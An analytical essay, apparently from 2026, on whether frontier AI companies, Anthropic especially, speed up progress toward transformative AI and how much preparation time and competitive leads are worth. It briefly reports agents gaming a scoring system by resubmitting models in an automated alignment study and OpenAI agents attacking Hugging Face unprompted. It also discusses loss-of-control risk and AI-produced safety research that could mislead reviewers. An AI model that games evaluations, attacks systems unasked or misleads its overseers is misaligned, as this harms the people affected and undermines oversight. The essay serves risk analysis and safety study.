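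Karnofsky replied that it is "a big leap" from a product arriving some months earlier to transformative AI arriving earlier by the same amount. He asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held back ChatGPT but still released GPT-4 when it did. Research would have continued in the meantime, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and the companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at close to full speed.

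How much the delay would have mattered depends on how investors behave. If they respond to the best system they can see, a later ChatGPT would have made little difference once GPT-4 was out. If money and talent take a fixed time to arrive after the excitement starts, the delay would have mattered more. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was in between. He also pointed out that a later ChatGPT would have meant later attention from policymakers, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down.

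The critic thought three to five months was the minimum speedup, because earlier products bring in talent, money and computing power that speed up everything afterwards. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that some release or demonstration would almost certainly have attracted those resources before transformative AI arrived, and that moving all such events forward by three months doesn't obviously move its arrival forward by more than three months. He is right if the events would have followed in the same order at the same speed. The critic's argument depends on a lasting increase in the rate of progress, which the critic didn't show.

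The table compares these guesses, using the earlier assumption that a lost year of preparation adds 2 points of risk.

| Who made the guess | What caused the speed-up | Speed-up | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His work on RLHF and early language models | A few days | About 0.02 points |
| Christiano | 2–5% more total investment in AI | 1–2 weeks | 0.04–0.08 points |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.04–0.15 points |
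| Habryka | The investment and racing that followed ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.3–0.6 points |
| Karnofsky's critic | Anthropic's existence over nine months | 3–5 months | 0.5–0.8 points |

In the worked example, the company's better chance of leading was worth 0.75 points. Christiano's speed-ups are too small to cancel that benefit, but the critic's highest figure is large enough. If a lost year adds 5 points, a speed-up of about eight weeks is enough to cancel the benefit, and Habryka's whole range is at least that high. None of these people was estimating what a company would add by accelerating in 2026, but their disagreement about s is wide enough to determine whether acceleration is justified.

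Karnofsky also said he had been considerably more negative about the careful lab in mid-2022, when he was worried about this kind of acceleration. After ChatGPT came out, he thought one more company would add much less. That may well be true, but it also means that each acceleration makes the next one easier to justify.

### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

The largest claims concern work that Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. A 2025 essay argues that they acted as moderate accelerationists. Its author describes it as a countercase, not a balanced analysis, and much of its evidence comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

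Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand specialised chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single model. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues doubted it would work, and others wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He hoped to increase OpenAI's lead and, according to the essay, also wanted time to make the models safe before their commercial release.

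This was an early version of the argument for a fast, careful developer, but the restraint didn't last. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, which Amodei hadn't intended, according to the essay. That January, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and several other future Anthropic founders had published their scaling laws paper, which gave competitors a reason to expect that larger models would be better.

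Competitors responded unevenly. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but that Google's leaders did so only after ChatGPT frightened them. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, didn't get them, and had to find their own computing power. Large Chinese companies added language models to their research without giving up other projects.

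Google's hesitation is evidence against the idea that somebody else would have built a model like GPT-3 at the same time. Google had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT models are based, and had plenty of money. Its leaders still hesitated for about two years after seeing GPT-3, so they probably weren't about to build it themselves. Hao concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to spend on OpenAI's scale before ChatGPT. The essay guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years.

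But Google's hesitation suggests that publication sped up the field less than critics sometimes assume. The scaling laws and GPT-3 persuaded researchers, but the executives who controlled the budgets waited until they saw a popular product. EleutherAI's claim that the paper's release did nearly all the damage from GPT-3 may be true of small groups of enthusiasts, but it seems less true of the largest companies.

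Getting a chatbot a few years earlier also does not mean getting transformative AI a few years earlier. Chips would have kept improving during a delay, so a later start might have led to faster progress afterwards (the overhang argument). Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, all senior figures at OpenAI, supported the push for a very large model along with Amodei. Anthropic's founders are therefore responsible for an unknown part of OpenAI's speed-up of the field.

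However large the speed-up was, Anthropic can't undo it by going slower now. The episode is mainly useful as a warning about plans to build fast and release slowly, because the people who build a system may not control its release.

Anthropic's founding also contributed to the speed-up. One person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that scaling laws meant training frontier models would keep getting more expensive, so "we're on a clock". The essay describes a pattern in which people who distrusted DeepMind founded OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI founded Anthropic. Both companies were meant to be safer alternatives, but founding them also added two competitors to the field.

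A new company's staff and money count towards s only to the extent that the field would not have had them otherwise. Anthropic's founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI, and Amazon, which invested $8 billion in Anthropic, might have spent part of that on other AI projects. Some of Anthropic's funding was probably new to the field, though. In 2023, a leaked presentation to investors described a plan to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best of the day, and a plan like that can attract money that would otherwise have gone outside AI.

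For the next year or so, Anthropic's products were not far ahead of anyone's. The essay lists a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) in 2023, a model that many programmers preferred in March 2024, and the first release of a model that could operate a web browser in October 2024, but concedes that none was a major advance on the state of the art. Anthropic probably had little direct effect on the date in those years, and whatever it added came through competition and investment.

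### AI that helps build AI

By 2026, Anthropic was using its own models for much of its engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage when the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the Anthropic essay, think this is leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

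An organisation that produces eight times as much code may speed up its research by much less. Suppose that writing code used to take up 30% of the time needed to develop a new model, and now takes an eighth as long. Development would then be about 1.36 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. Development would be twice as fast only if coding had taken up about 57% of the time. Even this calculation is generous, since some of the extra code may come from AI writing longer programs, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The code figures therefore don't establish the November claim that Anthropic had doubled its pace in a year.

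Scientific American quotes Anthropic as writing, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable".

How much one company's AI coding tools speed up the field depends heavily on whether its rivals have equally good tools. Suppose transformative AI is two years of work away at the old pace, and AI coding makes development 1.36 times as fast. A company with these tools would finish in about 18 months. If its rivals have equally good tools of their own, they would also finish in about 18 months, and the company would hardly change when transformative AI arrives. If only the company has them, it may bring transformative AI forward by as much as six months. OpenAI and Google have coding models too, so the true figure is probably well below six months, but it could rise if one company pulled ahead and kept its best system to itself.

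An unreleased model that is good at AI research helps only its owner, whereas a published method moves the whole field forward and gives its inventor little advantage. The model adds to its owner's lead, and that lead counts fully towards s if the owner builds transformative AI first. Selling the model reduces the advantage, because engineers at other companies may then use it or learn from how it behaves.

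Faster progress also reduces the time a small advance saves. If capability doubled every four months instead of every year, a one-off gain of 5% would save about nine days instead of 26. A gain that helps build the next model is a larger danger, because it can increase the rate of progress.

One writer in the debate about Anthropic's strategy thought that its work on automated AI research shortens the time to powerful AI "at least a little", but not by very much. There are so few frontier companies that Anthropic puts some extra pressure on OpenAI to release products sooner. But the writer thought Anthropic had revealed little about reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) until OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already made the approach widely known. The writer thought that Amodei's work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had probably shortened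 the time significantly, which is also the view in the 2025 essay.

The same writer was more worried that Anthropic would make the race more hostile. If a leading company talks publicly about using self-improving AI to gain a lasting advantage, other companies and governments may decide they have to race for it too. This could do harm even if the date didn't change, and it belongs under the race effect, e, rather than the speed-up.

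### Why small contributions add up

Christiano guessed that his work put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. If a hundred people had each brought powerful AI forward by four days, and their effects added together, the total would be more than a year, even though each person's effect was tiny.

Effects don't always add together. Christiano complained that Habryka's method, if applied to every important event in recent AI, would account for far more investment than there was. If one person credits the boom to OpenAI, another to Google's transformer and a third to Microsoft's money, they may all be counting the same investment.

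It is just as easy to underestimate the effect of several labs by considering each one separately. Suppose three safety-focused labs are working on the same technique. The first will finish in January, the second in February and the third in March, and nobody else will find it for two years. If only the first lab stopped, the technique would arrive one month later. If only the second or third stopped, the date wouldn't change. Somebody else would develop the technique anyway if any one lab stopped, so the three individual effects add up to just one month. But if all three stopped, the technique would arrive about two years later.

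Conjecture called it dangerous for each alignment researcher to rely on this reasoning, because their small accelerations would quickly add up. A defender could answer that a company controls only its own decisions, so if its rivals would carry on regardless, it should count only its own effect, even if the combined effect is much larger. This is a fair answer when the rivals are indifferent to the company's choice. It is weaker when the companies are watching one another or speed up for the same reasons, since each company can then infer something from its own decision about what the others will do. A funder who supports all three labs, or a movement that supplies their staff, is choosing for the group and has to count the two years.

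Conjecture added that people gain money, prestige and published results by finding reasons to advance capabilities, so there will be many such reasons whether or not they are good. It wanted an overwhelming case for any particular acceleration. That standard is very high for work that might speed up the field by a few days, but more reasonable for a company with a lead of several months.

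## What a month of preparation is worth, and when

In the worked example, losing a year of preparation added a fixed amount of risk, 2 points in one version and 5 in another. But that amount probably changes as transformative AI gets closer, and much of the disagreement about speed is about when an extra month of preparation is worth having.

### A simple curve

Suppose preparation could at best remove 40 points of risk. People do the most useful work first, so the risk still left to remove shrinks at a rate of 20% a year. After t years of preparation, the remainder is

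40·e^(−0.2t) points

These numbers are only an illustration. The slope of the curve gives the cost of losing a little time.

| Years of preparation | Reducible risk left | Cost of a lost year | Cost of a lost month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 points | 1.1 points | 0.09 points |
| 5 | 14.7 points | 2.9 points | 0.25 points |
| 2 | 26.8 points | 5.4 points | 0.45 points |
| 1 | 32.7 points | 6.5 points | 0.55 points |

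(The slope is accurate only for small losses. Losing one whole year out of two costs 5.9 points, because the curve gets steeper as preparation shrinks.)

Losing a month of preparation therefore adds about five times as much risk with two years to prepare as with ten, which supports Hobbhahn and Räuker's view that short timelines count against acceleration. In the worked example, the company's three-month speed-up left the risk unchanged when losing a year added 3 points, which on this curve happens with about 4.9 years to go. If transformative AI is further away than that, the speed-up slightly lowers the risk, and if it is nearer, the speed-up raises it. With two years to go, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would lower the risk by more than 0.6 points if it pushed back the arrival of transformative AI by the full six weeks.

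A near date also leaves a company less time to speed up the field. For the earlier example of a company that makes the whole field 5% faster, the added risk on this curve is about half a point whether transformative AI is ten years away or two, and peaks at about 0.7 points when it is five years away. So a near date increases the added risk from a company that brings transformative AI forward by a fixed number of months, but makes little difference for one that speeds up the field by a fixed percentage.

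The value of c is an average over scenarios in which alignment is easier or harder. Alignment may be so easy that developers manage it at any speed, or so hard that another year wouldn't help. Time matters only in the cases in between. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the premise that some realistic scenarios are of this kind, with humanity dying or losing power unless alignment researchers get more time. If extra time never does harm, someone who thinks losing a year adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe must think there is a 5% chance that this particular year decides the outcome.

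### Early months and late months

The curve doesn't account for when the months of preparation occur. Timing matters if safety researchers need capable models to study, as Anthropic argued in 2023. Early months are then worth little, because researchers can't learn much from weak models, and the months just before transformative AI are very valuable.

The main claim of Amodei's September 2026 essay is that the value of extra time to prepare depends on when it comes. Amodei wrote that slowing down made "little sense" in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world, and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compared working on their alignment to studying "the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.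 He had changed his mind about pace because of the acceleration since that summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

As a second illustration, suppose transformative AI is five years away. For the first three years, models are weak and the reducible risk shrinks at 5% a year. For the last two, models are capable and it shrinks at 40% a year. The 40 points of reducible risk fall to 15.5, close to the 14.7 on the simple curve. But losing three months from the early period adds 0.2 points of risk, while losing three months from the late period adds 1.6. The worked example's 0.75-point benefit of leadership exceeds the first loss but is less than half the second.

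It therefore matters which months a speed-up removes. Bringing forward the models of 2023 mostly shortened the time people spent with even weaker ones, whereas a company that uses its best models in 2026 to build their successors faster is shortening the time with models that Amodei considers worth studying. His reasoning is a fairly good excuse for a developer's past speed but a poor excuse for speed now.

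It is also a convenient view for someone who ran an AI company in 2023. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that neither Amodei nor Altman signed the open letter that March calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some of the work Amodei now wants time for could have started then. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he lists "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability and testing. He also wants more time for public deliberation. Nobody needs a powerful model to improve a company's security or draft a law. Researchers also developed RLHF on models far weaker than those of 2023, and it carried over to much stronger ones. Amodei is probably right that a month of alignment research is worth more now, but "little sense" is too strong for preparation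 as a whole.

Others doubt that a year or two would be enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", even if AI speeds up the safety research. This is compatible with Amodei's claim about a year or two. On the simple curve, going from two years of preparation to four removes about 9 of the 27 points that remain, which is a great reduction by most standards, but getting below 4 points takes eleven and a half years. Lifland does disagree with Amodei about whether to pause. He also thinks it unlikely that one country can make the risk very small by slowing down without an international agreement, which he takes Amodei to believe.

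### Moving early to avoid an overhang

The overhang argument builds on the idea that if late months are worth more than early ones, it makes sense to give up some early months to get more late ones. An overhang is unused capacity, usually computing power, that allows a sudden jump in capability once a restraint ends. Suppose developers stop training larger models for two years while chipmakers keep doubling the supply of computing power every six months. When the developers start again, they have 16 times as much and can skip several generations of models. If they had kept going, they would have passed through the same range in smaller steps and had time to study each one.

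In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, divided the possible futures into four, according to whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful systems is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

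In the two-period illustration, one month added to the late period makes up for eight months lost from the early one. A company that cut eight months from the early period by speeding up AI development would break even if this lengthened the late period by one month. That isn't absurd to hope for, but it depends on faster progress early on actually slowing progress later.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would. The argument takes the supply of chips as given, but Altman later tried to have far more of them made. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts these plans with his 2023 argument, since someone worried about unused computing power has a reason not to add to it. A commenter on the same essay also pointed out that starting a takeoff earlier makes it slower if its end date is fixed. Otherwise, the end may just come earlier too.

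Christiano had argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate what AI could do and progress would be more abrupt once they found out. Conjecture's more basic objection was that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model reason step by step. A few people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Developers then trained their models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. Conjecture believed that the delay had slowed progress drastically. It also argued that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities are safe in which model, so each one that developers extract carries some chance of disaster.

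One commenter on Conjecture's post replied that Christiano had never denied that closing an overhang advances capabilities. He was claiming a benefit as well as a cost, so Conjecture needed to show that the cost was larger. Another commenter argued that closing an overhang is clearly good if somebody would almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early does not affect later progress. The commenter imagined a button that makes half of the remaining research happen at once, then pauses research for as long as that saved before it resumes as normal. Pressing it would leave the final date unchanged and give people years to study much better models.

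The second condition is very hard to meet because nothing guarantees the pause. Impressive models attract money, and researchers learn from them how to build better ones. ChatGPT did at least attract money, whatever the size of its effect. Nick Bostrom's advice to move fast includes a later pause. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman also expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. A company that cites the overhang as a reason for speed is therefore relying on someone to slow down later.

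Neither Altman nor Conjecture offered a case of another technology that people held back while the inputs kept improving, which would be an obvious test of whether progress leaps when the restraint ends. The recent history of AI doesn't support Altman's argument, since Amodei reports drastically faster progress from the summer of 2026 after three years of rapid development. Nobody knows how the same years would have gone with a slower start. But Amodei attributes the acceleration mainly to AI helping to build AI, and using up spare chips early does nothing to prevent that.

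### The hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives an exact rule for when a delay is worthwhile. He models a takeoff that begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, which judges that the takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. He stresses that these are judgments, not estimates.

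Danger in the model has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability rises, not on how fast. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

F is capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The functions h and k give the state hazard and the step hazard before any protection. If the hazards over the whole takeoff add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to H = 1.386.

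Now suppose the developer pauses for a month. Step hazard stops, but people still live with the current model, whose state hazard Gan calls w, the hazard of standing still. Meanwhile, researchers add an amount of knowledge m, which lowers every later hazard by about that fraction. Gan writes A for the hazard still ahead. The value of the month is

m·A − w

and the delay pays when this is positive. The rule assumes that the developer afterwards follows the same path it would have followed anyway.

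At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month of preparation removes 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. Multiplying this by the 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe at full speed gives a gain of about 2.9 percentage points for one month, while the worked example assumed 2 points for a year. At that rate, losing about eight days would cancel the company's whole benefit from leadership. With a 10% risk at full speed and equally productive research, a month is worth only about 0.8 points.

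These figures are less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project guessed that government limits on each company's risk, with outside assessors, would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and chooses m to match, so that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The high value of a month therefore comes mostly from the AI Futures Project's guess, and nobody has measured m.

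The value of a month of preparation falls steadily over the takeoff and becomes negative at month 15.9, after which a pause does more harm than good. Three quarters of the danger comes in roughly the last three months. By then the current model is already dangerous to keep around, and little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. A pause is useful until month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, but only until month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

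This qualifies the view that late months are precious. The best time to learn is when models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them but not yet dangerous enough to make waiting risky. Gan also tests the assumption that stronger models make safety research more productive. Even when productivity triples over the takeoff, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning, because waiting leaves the earlier steps unprotected. The best start moves to month 9.2 only if he also assumes that half of what researchers learn loses its value as models improve. Waiting until then cuts the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8. These results don't refute Amodei's claim about 2023, since the models in Gan's takeoff are all far beyond bacteria. But they count against a company's plan to race through most of the takeoff and stop near the end.

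#### How growing computing power changes the answer

Computing power in Gan's scenario doubles every six months whether or not the developer pauses. A developer that starts a year late can therefore follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. Gan uses this to design a policy in which the developer spends a year on safety alone, then carries out its planned development exactly a year late. Even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as Gan's fitted figure, the risk falls to 8%. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

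A developer may instead use the extra computing power to go faster after the pause. Gan works out a case in which developers learn nothing from safety research. Without growth in computing power, a pause then only increases the risk. With growth, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the developer later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels of capability. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8.

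This is almost the opposite of the overhang argument, in which a pause is dangerous because of the sudden rush that follows. The difference comes from Gan's assumption that a jump carries the same step hazard as a slow climb over the same distance. Gan acknowledges that if jumping is more dangerous than climbing, catching up could add risk. So people who disagree about overhangs may really disagree about whether fast progress is dangerous in itself or only because it leaves less time to prepare.

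Slowing down lowers the risk only if someone uses the extra time to improve protection, and it can otherwise raise the risk. A developer might devote a quarter of its computing power to safety and cut the share for capability research from half to 7.7%, which makes the takeoff last 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the risk by 5.4 points, because people spend longer with dangerous models. Making capability researchers use models that are 21 months old raises the risk by 16.8 points.

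Gan applies this to a regulator that might want to promise both to keep the monthly hazard at or below a ceiling and to let no level of capability arrive more than a year late. The year stands for the time a rival would need to catch up. Without any protection, the final model's state hazard in the scenario is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The 18-month takeoff and the permitted year of delay give the regulator 30 months. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

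The model is heavily simplified. It treats the rival as a fixed deadline, and it assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does and that outside assessors can measure the hazard. It is still useful for showing what someone has to believe about safety research to put a definite value on a month of preparation.

### When AI does the safety research

AI might change how much a month of preparation is worth by doing the safety research itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models that help build their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way. A larger study followed in August.

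In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

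The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. A method received zero unless it improved every one of these scores, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting a single test. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden, rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, and forbade the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. For all ten problems, the leading method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

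For comparison, on seven of the ten problems, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

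The agents' result is impressive for the price, but comparing 85% with 20% overstates their advantage. The human figure is the average of six proposals whose writers had no chance to test or revise them, while the agents' figure comes from the best results of long searches. Against the best human proposal on deception, Anthropic puts the agents' advantage at only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, partly because picking the best of roughly 150 noisy results exaggerates the winner's score.

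In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to make an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 safer. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The study covers only problems that people can already measure, and doesn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback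 is easier to get.

Faster safety research can make losing a year of preparation more or less harmful, depending on how much time there is. On the simple curve, suppose AI doubles the rate at which risk shrinks, from 20% to 40% a year. With ten years of preparation, the risk added by losing a year falls from 1.1 points to 0.3, because researchers have nearly finished by then. With two years, it rises from 5.4 points to 7.2, because researchers achieve more each year and still have plenty left to do. Faster research lowers the total risk in both cases. So someone who expects transformative AI within two years and is optimistic about automated safety research has a stronger reason to protect those two years.

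AI also speeds up capability research. If it doubles the pace of both, two years of preparation shrink to one, but researchers do the same amount of safety work and the reducible risk stays at 26.8 points. If capability research becomes twice as fast and safety research only one and a half times as fast, the reducible risk rises to 29.6 points. A large absolute improvement in safety research may therefore not be enough if capability research speeds up more. Altman wrote in 2023 that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress.

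Automated research may also look better than it is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Much alignment research involves judgments that humans make badly, such as how far a test on a weak model applies to a stronger one. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

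Deciding how to combine test results is another such judgment. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they share the same flaw, perhaps because copies of one model designed them, all three could miss it 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws to be shared more widely across AI-produced research than across human research, because the agents have the same weights and training data. Other sciences correct such errors by trying again, but a company that deploys a dangerous system because of a mistaken assessment may not get the chance. The same mistake would also lead the company to see almost no value in another month of preparation before deployment.

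## How long leads last and what they can be spent on

A company that is three months ahead can delay its next step by up to three months and still take it first, as long as its rivals don't speed up. It could use the time to test its current model, fix the problems it finds and protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). Karnofsky's successful careful lab and Buterin's plan C both depend on using a lead this way. How much a lead is worth depends on how long it is and whether the company knows it has one.

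### How long the best model stays the best

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models held first place after GPT-4, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led for the longest, at 98 days.

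Seven weeks understates how long a company can stay in front, because a model also loses first place when its own developer replaces it. OpenAI held first place on Epoch AI's scores for all but about three weeks between August 2025 and June 2026, with six models. But this doesn't mean OpenAI could have stopped for ten months. A better measure of its lead is the time until a rival released a higher-scoring model, which can be worked out from the same data.

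| Leading model | Released | First rival model to score higher | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
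| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

The median lead is nine weeks, and only GPT-5 was more than three months ahead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement of 30 November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The scores support his claim, and if anything, "a few months" overstates the typical gap.

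These numbers are fragile, though, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the best score as a change at the top, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores when it adds new benchmarks. In another edition of the data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which would cut Codex's lead from 70 days to 14. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap amounted to only about a week of progress.

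### The developers further behind

According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models since January 2026. But at 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months evidently depends a good deal on how one measures it.

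Every model that has held first place since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. This roughly matches Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, especially when judged by how far Chinese developers would push the frontier themselves. That distinction is reasonable, because the seven-month lag reflects how quickly they have matched existing models, and building something new may take them much longer.

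A six-week delay would therefore use up only about a fifth of the leading American company's average lead over Chinese developers, but it could easily eliminate the company's lead over another American developer.

### Leads that nobody can see

Epoch AI's index covers models after their release, so it can miss a lead that a company has only in unreleased models. Anthropic probably had such a lead while it held back its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026, although OpenAI was first in the public ranking throughout that period. In early February, the best public model scored just under 156. If Anthropic's unreleased models were already about as good as Claude Fable 5, its best public model in June, the company was 5 points ahead, or more than four months at the usual rate of progress. OpenAI released a model with an equally high score in late April, so the lead may have been two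 or three months, or less if OpenAI had also held back its model for a while.

The ranking of developers in late 2026 is no clearer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, reports that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claims the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google's own claim about one coding index isn't enough to establish who leads overall.

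This uncertainty limits how much of a lead a company can safely use. Suppose a company's best guess is that it is three months ahead, but any lead from zero to six months is equally likely. If it waits six weeks, there is a 23% chance that a rival overtakes it, even though six weeks is less than half of the lead it expects. A company that badly wants to stay first will wait for less time than its best guess would allow, or not wait at all. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for a different purpose, but they might help here if they could tell several companies roughly where they stand without passing on trade secrets.

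### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Six weeks is 46% of a three-month lead, two thirds of the nine-week median in the table, and almost twice as long as Google stayed ahead with Gemini 3 Pro. By these measures, Amodei was right to call the delay "very substantial".

The loss from a six-week delay looks smaller when measured in capability. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is less than the margin of error on most models' scores. The loss is larger if progress is now faster, because a company that improves its models twice as fast gives up twice as much capability for each week it waits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the November claim that Anthropic had doubled its pace. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to review internal data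 and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's estimate covers "well specified tasks", and its researchers credited much of the increase to help from AI.

The delay might also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Small-scale research and development continued inside the company, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports, and Anthropic also reviewed its training data, so the training run may go better when it starts. But its most sensitive models now have to run on tightly restricted computing clusters, and moving more than 100 people to safety work could slow the company for much longer than six weeks, unless they move back.

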